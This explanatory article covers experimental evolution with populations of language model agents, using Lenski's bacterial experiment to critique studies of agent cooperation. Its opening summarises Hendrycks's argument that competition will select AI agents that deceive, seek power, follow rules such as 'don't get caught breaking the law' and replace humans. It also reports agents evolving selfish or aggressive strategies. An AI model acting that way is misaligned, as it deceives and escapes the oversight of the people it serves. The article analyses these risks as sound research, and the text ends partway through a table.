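# Experimental evolution with populations of language model agents

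## What a selection claim says, and how microbiologists test one

Experimental evolution is the study of evolutionary change in populations that researchers keep under conditions they choose. Most of this work uses organisms that breed quickly, especially bacteria, yeast and fruit flies. Since 2023, researchers have run comparable experiments on populations of language model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. A language model agent is a language model run with instructions, and often with tools such as a web browser, so that it acts over several steps. The experimenters let a population of agents work or compete, copy some of them with changes, drop the others, and repeat this over multiple generations. They may copy a set of instructions, a strategy for a game, a computer program, or the numerical weights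 of a small model.

Some of these experiments aim to produce better agents, since copying and altering whatever works takes few resources. Others respond to a prediction in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argued that competition among companies and armed forces will spread AI agents that deceive, seek power and take over human roles, even if nobody sets out to build agents with those traits. The argument assumes that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the motive, as when a cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest. In one of Hendrycks's hypothetical illustrations, some firms give their agents the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", while others forbid lawbreaking altogether.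 The laxer agents have more options, so on average they do better, and firms with weaker designs copy them. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented coordination across the world economy could stop the process. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument within a broader survey of dangers.

Hendrycks's paper mainly concerns AI systems that did not exist in 2023, so it argues from general conditions and from analogies, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs and the succession of web browsers from Mosaic to Chrome. Researchers can use a laboratory population to test part of the claim, by measuring whether, and by how much, a given kind of competition makes deceptive or selfish behaviour more common in a given kind of agent. Whether selection will outweigh developers' deliberate choices is harder to test, because that depends on markets and laws that experiments do not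 reproduce.

### Variation, heredity and differential reproduction

According to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, a population evolves by natural selection when its members differ from one another (variation), when offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and when members with some traits leave more offspring than members with others (differential reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes or cells. In their review *Experimental evolution*, Kawecki, Lenski and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that natural selection is "substrate-neutral", and they describe Avida, a computing platform whose organisms are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Researchers were therefore running evolution experiments on non-living systems well before anyone applied the method to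 language models.

Among language model agents, variation usually comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. Fifty agents can run on the same model and still behave differently because one prompt asks for caution and another for speed. Behaviour also varies because a model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely piece. At any temperature above zero, two agents with identical prompts may make different decisions in the same situation. That difference can decide which of them survives, but the survivor's offspring inherit only the prompt, not the random choices that helped it survive.

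Heredity requires a heritable unit, meaning whatever passes from parent to offspring. In many of the experiments the system prompt is the only heritable unit, because the offspring runs on the same model as the parent, with the parent's instructions or an altered version of them. The procedure that alters a heritable unit during copying is the mutation operator, and with agents it is usually a language model told to rewrite the text. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, recounts how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that mutations which make the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* resistant to a virus can occur before the cells meet the virus. Exposure makes resistant cells more common but does not create them. A language model that rewrites a prompt, by contrast, has been trained on a lot of text about what good instructions look like, and may be told to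 improve the prompt. In that respect it resembles human culture, where people pass on what they learn during their lives.

Differential reproduction depends on fitness, the expected number of copies that a variant leaves in a given environment. An experimenter may use a game score, a bank balance in a simulated market or a test result to decide which prompts to copy, but selection occurs only if some trait of the prompt changes its expected number of copies. If the experimenter picks the survivors by throwing dice, some prompts will still leave many copies and others none, even though no variant has an advantage.

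These conditions are easy to satisfy in a laboratory. Hendrycks argues that AI development also satisfies them, though this is disputable for deployed systems. Even when all of them hold, they imply only that selection will act on some trait, not which trait will spread or how strong the effect will be compared with everything else that changes a population.

### The Price equation

Selection, in the sense that matters for Hendrycks's claim, is change in a population that happens because some traits cause their carriers to leave more copies than others do. Drift is change due to chance in which individuals leave copies. Mutation bias is a tendency of the mutation operator to push a trait in one direction regardless of who reproduces. All three can change a trait's average, which is what most experiments report.

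A formula that bears the name of George Price helps to take them apart. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, uses it to divide any evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. Let z be an individual's trait value, for example the share of test questions that an agent answers correctly under its prompt. Let w be the number of copies the individual leaves, and Δz the difference between the average trait value of those copies and its own. A bar over a letter, like the letter E, denotes an average over the population. Then

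Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where Δz̄ is the change in the population's mean trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), equals the average of the products wz minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive when individuals with high trait values leave more copies than the rest.

The formula follows from counting copies. A parent that leaves w copies counts w times in the next generation, so the new mean is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old mean z̄ and collecting terms gives the formula's two parts. The formula therefore holds for any population with parents and offspring, whatever they consist of, and Hendrycks relies on this generality when extending Darwin's reasoning beyond biology.

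In a hypothetical example, four prompts have accuracies of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5. The experimenter keeps the best two, makes two copies of each, and has a language model rewrite every copy, which lowers each copy's accuracy by 0.1. The average number of copies per prompt, w̄, is 1. The average of wz, copies times accuracy, is (2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.7, so the covariance is 0.7 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. The transmission term is (2 × −0.1 + 2 × −0.1)/4 = −0.1. Selection therefore raises mean accuracy by 0.2 and rewriting lowers it by 0.1, for a new mean of 0.6.

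Now suppose there is no selection. Each prompt leaves exactly one copy, and the rewriting model adds 0.1 to every prompt's score. The covariance is zero, the transmission term is +0.1, and the mean again rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Accuracy of parent | Copies left, with selection | Accuracy of each copy | Copies left, without selection | Accuracy of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | none | 1 | 0.3 |
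| 0.4 | 0 | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean 0.5 | 1 | Mean 0.6 | 1 | Mean 0.6 |

These two populations have the same means but will change differently in later generations. In the population under selection, the best two prompts of the new generation both have an accuracy of 0.7. Selection now adds only 0.1 and rewriting removes 0.1, so the mean stays at 0.6. All four prompts are then equally accurate, so selection can no longer raise the mean, and the next round of rewriting lowers it to 0.5. The mean of the population without selection rises by 0.1 a generation until it nears the ceiling. Real rewriting would scatter the copies' accuracies around those of their parents instead of shifting each by the same amount. Frank points out that unbiased changes of this kind don't alter the direction of evolution but can add variation, which selection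 needs in order to continue.

When selection and transmission pull in opposite directions, they can reach a balance. Suppose copying turns a normal variant into an inferior one at a rate μ, never the reverse, and the inferior variant leaves a fraction s fewer copies. A classic result is that the inferior variant's frequency settles at μ/s. For example, if rewriting makes an honest prompt deceptive in 2 per cent of copies, and deceptive prompts leave 20 per cent fewer copies, deception settles at 10 per cent of the population, even though selection works against it in every generation. Finding deceptive agents at the end of a run is therefore poor evidence that competition favoured them.

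According to Frank, the transmission term matters more relative to selection when lineages go through more rounds of copying for each round of selection between them. This term also includes the effects of self-revision, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions after feedback and no agent's copy replaces another. If all the agents in a population revise themselves in the same direction, the population will change quickly without any selection between them.

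### Why one run proves little

The covariance term uses the number of copies each individual actually left, whereas fitness is the expected number, and in a single run the two can differ a good deal. If the experimenter ignored accuracy and drew two of the four prompts at random to leave two copies each, there would be six possible pairs. The pair with the best two prompts gives a covariance of 0.2, the same as deliberate selection gave. Another pair gives 0.1, two give zero, and the remaining two give −0.1 and −0.2. The average over many repetitions is zero, but in a third of all runs the covariance would be positive and look like selection for accuracy.

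For this reason biologists repeat the whole experiment. A replicate run is an independent repetition from the same starting point, and three replicates would all show the full 0.2 by luck once in 216 attempts. Kawecki and colleagues insist that populations, not individuals, are the units of replication in tests of evolutionary hypotheses. A thousand agents in one run count as one observation because they descend from the same few survivors and share the effects of the same accidents. Larger populations do help by weakening drift. A harmful variant can take over by chance when the effective population size is smaller than the reciprocal of its disadvantage. With twenty agents, this includes variants that leave up to 5 per cent fewer copies than their rivals, and usually some worse ones, because the effective size is usually smaller than the number of agents.

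Replicates don't protect against mutation bias. If the rewriting model tends to make prompts politer, it will do so in every run, and the runs will agree even if selection had no effect. A neutral control exposes the bias by using the same copying and mutation operator while the experimenter picks survivors and parents at random. This removes selection, and drift averages out over replicates, so any steady trend that remains comes from the rewriting. To support a claim of selection, the selected runs must differ from the neutral runs by more than the neutral runs differ among themselves.

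Even a covariance that recurs in every replicate and is missing from the controls may not show that the trait itself was selected. A correlated response is change in a trait that is not itself under selection but is tied to one that is. Vaccine makers have exploited this for decades. They passed the polio, measles and yellow fever viruses through other host species or artificial media, which selected for growth in the new surroundings, and the viruses lost their ability to harm humans as a by-product. Similarly, fruit flies that evolved later ageing became less fertile early in life. A prompt passes to the next generation whole, so a sentence that raises accuracy can carry along another that makes the agent secretive. Secretive agents would then multiply even though secrecy did not help them reproduce.

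The worked example is also limited because the experimenter chose the winners by accuracy. Kawecki and colleagues class this as artificial selection and exclude it from experimental evolution, where selection can act on any trait that affects reproduction under the conditions imposed. An artificial-selection experiment cannot show whether competition favours the chosen trait, because the experimenter decided in advance that the trait would increase reproduction. Its correlated responses can still be informative, and for harmful traits they may be the most interesting result.

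### Lenski's twelve flasks

Microbiologists have had a long time to develop safeguards against these errors, and one experiment uses most of them. In February 1988 Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain, each in a flask of dilute glucose solution. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings, and use up the glucose. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment, which spent a period at the University of Texas at Austin, has reached 82,000 generations and is now led by Jeffrey Barrick.

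Much of the evolution was repeatable. After 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. But one population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the medium has always contained but *E. coli* cannot normally consume in the presence of oxygen. This happened after about 31,000 generations, and Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by 75,000 generations. An experimenter with only one population might have concluded that selection reliably produces citrate feeding or that it cannot produce it at all, depending on which population it was.

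There are twelve lines only because the shaking incubators hold flasks in multiples of twelve, and how the lines began matters more than their number. Each grew from a separate colony, and each colony from a single cell, so the lines started with almost no genetic variation in common. Experiments on flies usually start from a mixed base population, because flies breed too slowly for experimenters to wait for new mutations. When replicate fly populations change in the same way, they have often just selected from the same initial variants, which Lenski distinguishes from parallel evolution proper. The same distinction applies to agents. If every run starts from the same fifty varied prompts, the runs may agree only because the same prompt was the best of the fifty each time.

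Lenski's group also had to check whether parallel changes came from selection or from some stretches of DNA mutating more readily than others. They sequenced 264 clones from the twelve populations. In the lines that had kept a normal mutation rate, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein fell within 2 per cent of the protein-coding genes, but two populations very rarely shared the identical mutation. If mutation-prone sites had been responsible, the same DNA changes should have appeared repeatedly. Different changes in the same genes point to selection on what those genes do. An analogous test for prompts would check whether independent runs arrive at the same behaviour through different wordings, or whether the same stock phrase from the rewriting model appears in all of them.

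Lenski keeps the environment as simple and constant as he can, with one medium of known composition, a temperature of 37 °C, and no predators or competing species. In *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)*, he concedes that this does not resemble life in nature and compares it to the stripped-down conditions of a physics experiment. Because the environment is constant, changes in the bacteria can't be explained as responses to shifts in their surroundings. The single scarce sugar and the low cell density limit frequency-dependent selection, where a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. When that dependence is strong, a variant's fitness can't be described by a single number.

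Lenski only partly succeeded in keeping the fitness of a bacterium from depending on which others are present. In one of his populations, two lineages had coexisted for more than 40,000 generations by 2017, one better at taking up glucose and the other better at living on acetate that the cells excrete. Such effects within a population are usually small compared with its overall gain in fitness over the ancestor, so his group can ignore them for long stretches of evolution. An experimenter whose agents play against one another can't ignore them, because an agent that cheats may do well among trusting partners and badly among other cheats.

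Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. Frozen cells do not evolve and can be revived, so researchers can measure an ancestor and its distant descendant side by side instead of relying on old measurements. After thawing both, they grow them for at least one full daily cycle under identical conditions before measuring. This controls for acclimation, the non-heritable adjustment a cell makes to its circumstances. Agents also adjust to whatever their current conversation contains, so an experimenter who wants to know what a population has inherited must restart ancestor and descendant from their prompts alone.

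To measure fitness, the researchers run a competition assay, which grows an evolved variant and its preserved ancestor together to see which leaves more copies. They tell the two apart by a neutral marker, the ability to digest the sugar arabinose. Six of the twelve populations descend from cells that can digest it and six from cells that cannot, and the flasks contain no arabinose, so the ability gives no advantage. *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Barrick, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researchers mix an evolved population with the ancestor of the opposite type, spread a diluted sample on a plate where one type forms red colonies and the other white, and count the colonies. They count again after the mixture has grown for one or more days. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates,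 so if the evolved cells double six times while the ancestor doubles five times, it is 1.2.

Lenski had checked beforehand that the two ancestral types were equally fit. Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard took a similar precaution around 1950, when they suspected that an invisible beneficial mutation had swept through one of their cultures. They competed a late strain against an earlier one, then repeated the experiment with the marker on the other strain. The late strain won both times, so the marker could not have been the cause. Lenski's marker also helps detect contamination. Whoever does the transfers alternates between the two types, so a white colony where only red should grow reveals a pipetting error.

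Measuring ancestor and descendant separately would be less work than competing them directly, but a direct contest covers the whole daily cycle, including the pause before growth begins, and any fault in a flask or an incubator affects both competitors equally. It can also reveal that a descendant loses to its ancestor despite a rising score. In a yeast experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams, an early evolved strain displaced the ancestor and a later one displaced the early strain, yet the later strain lost to the ancestor when the two competed directly. Arjan de Visser and Lenski tested 21 samples from different generations of one of the twelve populations against five competitors and found no such reversal.

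The microbial version of a neutral control is the mutation accumulation line, which Lenski's experiment does not include. The researcher lets a population grow, picks one cell at random, starts a new population from it, and repeats the process. Because each population has a single founder, selection has almost no effect, and nearly every mutation that does not kill the cell can persist. *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments* reports that such lines typically lose fitness on average and become less alike as the transfers continue. Researchers can run the control alongside a selected population. In *Evolution of Pseudomonas aeruginosa toward higher fitness under standard laboratory conditions*, five lines of the bacterium went through 45 transfers of a hundred cells each, while six control lines went through 44 transfers of a single cell.

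Choosing parents at random does not guarantee neutrality if competition takes place earlier in the cycle. *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae* reports that the average fitness of the lines rose even though each daily transfer went through a single colony. The paper traces the rise to selection inside the colonies, where millions of cells compete and starve before anyone picks the next founder. A neutral control for agents would have the same flaw if, for instance, the rewriting model wrote several drafts of each prompt and passed on the one it judged best.

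A selection experiment also has to run long enough for the population to respond. Under mild selection, a microbial population may need 200 generations or more before its first beneficial mutations have spread to every member. Lenski planned for 2,000 generations because only one or two mutations had probably taken over in an earlier experiment of 400. Populations that begin with a lot of variation respond much faster, often within 10 to 20 generations. Kawecki and colleagues regard such figures as optimistic, since experiments that produce no evolutionary response often go unpublished.

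Finally, the frozen samples allow replays, in which a researcher thaws a population from an intermediate generation, restarts it several times, and sees whether an outcome recurs. Replays helped to show that the crucial mutation for citrate feeding depended on changes that had accumulated earlier in that lineage. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, still found it unclear why the ability took so long to appear and why it had appeared only once.

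Lenski's group used the same method to investigate an extinction. A minority of cells that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate feeders for over 10,000 generations, then died out. The group restarted twenty populations from frozen samples taken at each of two earlier time points, and the extinction did not recur in any of the forty. Lenski suspects a laboratory error, perhaps impure water, a mistake in the medium or soap left in a flask. Without the frozen samples, most people would have assumed that the citrate feeders had outcompeted the minority.

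## Cooperation across generations of agents: the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language model agents play an economic game for ten generations, with the poorer half dropping out after each. They wanted to know whether the agents would learn to help those who had helped others, and whether the answer depends on which language model the agents use. They call the process cultural evolution because new agents learn from the strategies of the survivors. They also treat it as an idealised model of the market for AI agents, where users drop agents that do badly and companies replace them. Several later experiments on cooperation among language model agents copy or criticise this design.

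They found large differences between models. Whether selection produced those differences is much less clear.

### Indirect reciprocity

In a donor game, players meet in pairs. The donor may give up some of its resources, and the recipient receives twice that amount, so a gift makes the group richer and the donor poorer. In this version, every agent starts with 10 units and plays 12 rounds. If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10. If every donor gives everything, the total rises from 20 units per pair to 30 in the first round and doubles in each of the eleven later rounds, so the average agent ends with 30,720.

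People who expect to meet again can give in the hope of a return gift. Vallinder and Hughes studied indirect reciprocity, where an individual helps someone because this makes a third party more likely to help them later. This depends on reputation. In a simple version that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed in 1998, an individual's "image score" rises when they give and falls when they withhold, and donors give only to recipients whose score is high enough. Free riders then can't spread as long as qb > c, where c is the cost of a gift, b its benefit to the recipient, and q the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. If a gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as it costs the donor, donors need to know the score more than half of the time.

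The rule can fail because, in a population without free riders, individuals who give to everyone earn just as much as those who check scores first. Unconditional givers can therefore become common by chance, and free riders can then return. More robust norms take into account whom a donor refused, so an individual who withholds help from someone with a bad reputation keeps a good one. To apply such a norm, a donor needs second-order information, meaning how the recipient's own partners had behaved.

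### How a generation works

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each write a one-sentence strategy. The agents alternate between donor and recipient. In every round, the donor sees how much the recipient owns, what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, and to whom. The donor also sees what that partner had given in the round before, and so on for at most three rounds. The agents do not know how many rounds there will be, so they can't plan to stop giving in the last one.

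Vallinder and Hughes state that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would rule out direct repayment. This cannot be true for all twelve rounds, because an agent that gives in odd rounds can meet only the six agents that give in even rounds. Repeat meetings probably matter little, since the prompt for each donation does not list what the agent itself received earlier.

Agents who receive in the last round have an advantage unrelated to strategy. To remove it, Vallinder and Hughes run each generation's game twice, so that every agent is a last-round recipient once, and rank the agents by their average final holdings. The top six continue to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. New agents therefore inherit a sentence of strategy from up to six parents, and the model itself,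 sampled at a temperature of 0.8, introduces the mutations. Each model gets five runs of ten generations.

### What the three models did

Average final resources rose over the generations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fell in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, although from such a low level that the absolute change was tiny. Runs with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several of them resources rose for a while before cooperation crashed. In each model's best run, the share of resources that the average donor gave away grew by 4.35 per cent a generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and shrank by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. All three models are long superseded, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

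The strategies became longer. A first-generation Claude agent opened with a gift of 40 per cent, then gave the average of the gifts it could see, within fixed limits. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 per cent, weighted the three visible gifts by how recent they were, and gave less to recipients who had given under 24 per cent. GPT-4o's opening gifts fell, from 20 per cent in a first-generation example to 6 per cent and 1 per cent in two tenth-generation examples.

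Claude did not succeed reliably either. Cooperation took off in three of its five runs and failed in two. The average first-generation donation was 44 and 47 per cent in the failed runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population inevitably ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. This is plausible because agents respond to what others gave, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if the first generation had no influence on the outcome, the three most generous starts would be the three successes one time in ten. The supplement plots ten more Claude runs, so the idea could easily be tested by comparing their first-generation donations with their outcomes. More replicates would have cost little, since a run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and nine cents with Gemini.

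In a variant, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Experiments with human subjects have found that this option supports cooperation. Here it changed GPT-4o's results little and made Gemini's agents substantially poorer, because they punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters. Claude's agents became richer on average, which Vallinder and Hughes describe as making use of the mechanism. But they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, which is about four times in the 7,200 encounters of five runs, if both games of each generation count. The gain may be luck, since there were only five runs on each side and results differed widely between runs. If it is real, it must come mostly from the threat of punishment or from the changed wording of the prompt.

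Vallinder and Hughes also found that the three models behaved much as before when gifts were multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift and nothing about earlier partners, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This fits the theory that stable indirect reciprocity needs second-order information. But Vallinder and Hughes note that a longer record also tells a donor more about how generous the population is in general, which could have the same effect even if donors don't judge individual reputations.

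### Whether selection explains the rise in giving

Vallinder and Hughes correctly point out that their design has variation, transmission and selection, but this doesn't establish that selection caused the change in donations. There are three reasons to doubt that it did.

One is mutation bias. Let z̄ be the average share that donors give in one generation, S the average among the six agents that survive, and N the average among the six newcomers. If the survivors go on giving as before, the mean of the next generation is (S + N)/2, and the change is

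Δz̄ = (S − z̄) + (N − S)/2

The term S − z̄ is the selection part of the Price equation, and (N − S)/2 is the transmission part. Suppose generosity makes no difference to survival, so that S equals z̄, but the model tends to write strategies ten percentage points more generous than the ones it reads. The mean then rises by five points a generation, from 45 per cent in the first generation to 90 per cent in the tenth, without any selection for generosity.

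Vallinder and Hughes concede that their results are consistent with such a bias. In the Claude run they analysed, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, and in the GPT-4o run they were often less generous. This kind of bias would make giving rise with Claude and fall with GPT-4o even if the experimenters had picked the survivors at random. The bias is also hard to measure afterwards. Most strategies respond to what others gave, so the same strategy leads to larger gifts among generous partners, and survivors change their giving when newcomers join them. Vallinder and Hughes therefore say that a proper test would compare new strategies against a fixed background population. Other researchers have since directly measured how models alter text without selection.

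One detail in the strategies hints that rewriting has a large effect on them. Claude's tenth-generation example includes an instruction to give 7 per cent more in the final 14 per cent of rounds. Agents don't know how many rounds remain, so the instruction never takes effect, and selection can't have favoured it for its effect. Either the model added it because such clauses look like part of a good strategy, or it spread along with other clauses that did matter.

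Vallinder and Hughes also examined selection itself by comparing the donations of agents that survived with those of agents that did not, using the best run of each model. By their count, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. They call the effect quite weak. Even the Claude result could be chance, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time. Choosing the best runs could also have made selection look stronger than it usually is.

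Another reason for doubt is that the agents can react to the selection rule. Every agent reads in its system prompt that the best-performing half will survive and continue playing, and newcomers also see their predecessors' scores. Unlike the *E. coli* in Lenski's experiment, a language model can read the rule and work out which behaviour it rewards, and it has probably read about similar games in training. Some of the change between generations may therefore come from agents reasoning about the announced rule, and would occur even if Vallinder and Hughes never applied it. This affects any inference to deployed agents, which will usually not be told what decides whether their developers copy them.

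The remaining problem is that an agent survives if it is richer than half of its own group, while the main results show the average wealth of the whole group. Suppose that in the first round one donor gives away 5 of its 10 units and the other five donors give nothing. The group's total rises from 120 to 125 units, but the donor, with 5 units left, is now the poorest of the twelve. Selection within the group works against a gift that raises the average. Giving can improve a donor's rank only if later donors reward it with more than it gave away, and the gift also enriches a rival. Since Vallinder and Hughes never copy or discard whole groups, selection between groups can't compensate. Average wealth could therefore rise if selection favors generosity, if it has no effect on generosity, or even if it works against generosity but is outweighed by a bias toward generosity when strategies are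 rewritten.

A control run in which six agents chosen at random survive would address much of this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a neutral condition and also withholds the rules of the market from its agents. A competition assay, in which strategies from the tenth generation play in one group with strategies from the first, would also help. If the more generous descendants ended up poorer than their ancestors, selection is very unlikely to have made them generous.

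### Models and attitudes that spread by imitation

Each population in the donor game ran on a single model. In practice, agents from different companies will meet, and users will switch between them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude and then to translate each strategy into a short program. This produced 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. The programs stay fixed while a population of 512 simulated users evolves. Each user has a model and an attitude, and can adopt those of another user.

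The experiments used three games of 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players may contribute a unit to a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players each give up 1 unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but heavy harvesting can exhaust it permanently. Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so individual reputations can't form.

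In each generation the users play at least four games in random groups. Each user i then picks another user j at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a user's total payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of selection. The main experiments use β = 1. At this value users copy someone with an equal payoff half of the time, and someone with the largest possible advantage 73 per cent of the time. Mutation replaces the model or the attitude with a random alternative in 0.25 per cent of cases. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and for groups of 4 and of 64, and averaged over the last 100 generations.

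| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

The experiment by Willis and colleagues is a better test of selection than the donor game. No language model rewrites anything between generations, and mutation turns Collective into Selfish as often as the reverse. Without selection the Collective share would average 50 per cent, so a share of 11 per cent across 100 runs is strong evidence that selection worked against the Collective attitude. When Willis and colleagues weakened selection to β = 0.25, the shares in groups of 64 rose to between 23 and 36 per cent, as expected. However, nothing new can evolve in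 this design, because selection acts on only six combinations of model and attitude, whereas the strategies in the donor game could in principle improve for as long as the experiment went on.

Group size matters in the public goods game because a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/n, where n is the size of the group. That is half a unit with four players and about 0.03 with 64. A single player's example also has less influence in a large group. The most typical Selfish program by GPT-5.4 Mini for this game defects in the first and last rounds, and defects permanently once fewer than half of its opponents have cooperated in two consecutive rounds. A group of players using this program never cooperates. In groups of 64, users with GPT-5.4 Mini and a Selfish attitude made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game. Welfare there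 was 23 per cent, slightly below the 24 per cent that a group would score if everyone always defected.

Willis and colleagues think that cooperation survives in groups of four because of group selection. A small group sometimes consists entirely of Collective users by luck, does very well, and attracts imitators. If lucky groupings were the cause, making everyone play 16 games per generation instead of four should have weakened cooperation, because luck averages out. In their own check, however, the Collective share stayed at 40 per cent in the public goods game and fell only from 56 to 54 per cent in the common pool game. A more important reason may be that Collective programs are often conditional and can keep three partners cooperating by example.

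The attitude labels are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. With stronger selection (β = 4), users with Gemini and a Selfish attitude made up 87 per cent of the population in the common pool game with groups of four, yet welfare was 94 per cent. Gemini's Selfish programs tend to start by cooperating, and in small groups they leave enough of the resource intact.

### Newer models in the prisoner's dilemma

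In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players repeat the game, they can retaliate, which makes direct reciprocity possible. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a repeated version with strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protocol comes from an earlier paper by Willis and colleagues, which found a bias towards cooperation in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, under three styles of prompt. Twelve agents then evolved by a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent, until all the agents share one attitude.

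Here too, the expected result without selection is known, because under drift alone an attitude takes over with a probability equal to its initial share. With four agents of each attitude, that is 33 per cent. Aggressive agents took over in only 2 to 27 per cent of 500 runs, depending on the model and the prompt, and cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Even when eight of the twelve agents started aggressive, aggression won less often than the 67 per cent that drift predicts. But this result is fragile. When 10 per cent of moves flipped at random, aggression won more often in all twelve combinations, and from an aggressive majority it won in 52 to 77 per cent of runs.

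OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three models in the donor game in 2024, whereas its GPT-5.4 Mini is the most cooperative of the four here. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the generation of a model matters as well as its provider. But the change of game probably matters too, because GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish programs took over the large groups of Willis and colleagues. The model's aggressive strategies almost never cooperate, and against a single partner who can retaliate over 1,000 rounds, they earn less than half of what its cooperative strategies earn. The same refusal to cooperate is profitable in an anonymous group of 64, where nobody can single out a defector.

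The 500 runs per condition also all draw on one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, so they measure the randomness of the Moran process precisely but give little evidence of what would happen if the model wrote another 75. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limit. *Not a Monolith* (2026) applies the protocol to four Chinese models and shows how much the results can depend on which model translates the strategies into code. In the earlier study, each provider's own model translated its strategies, which confounded a tendency to cooperate with skill at programming. Here GPT-5.4 Mini translated all of them. With the plainest prompt, aggression took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperation was the most frequent winner in six of twelve combinations. When DeepSeek V4 translated a tenth of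 the strategies instead, that number rose to nine, while the low rates of aggressive takeover hardly changed.

### Selection among models, with and without institutions

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model play each other in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They then added rules known to make cooperation rational for selfish players. Players could repeat the game with the same partner, delegate their choice to a mediator whose plan everyone knows, or sign contracts that attach payments to actions. Under two reputation rules, players met changing partners and saw either the partner's record alone or also the records of the partner's earlier partners.

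Tewolde and colleagues modeled evolution with 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The method uses the average payoff of each model against every other and starts all models with equal shares of the population. A model's share then grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. The calculation includes no mutation or drift, so it shows what selection among these six models would do if users simply moved to whichever performed better.

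| Rule | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
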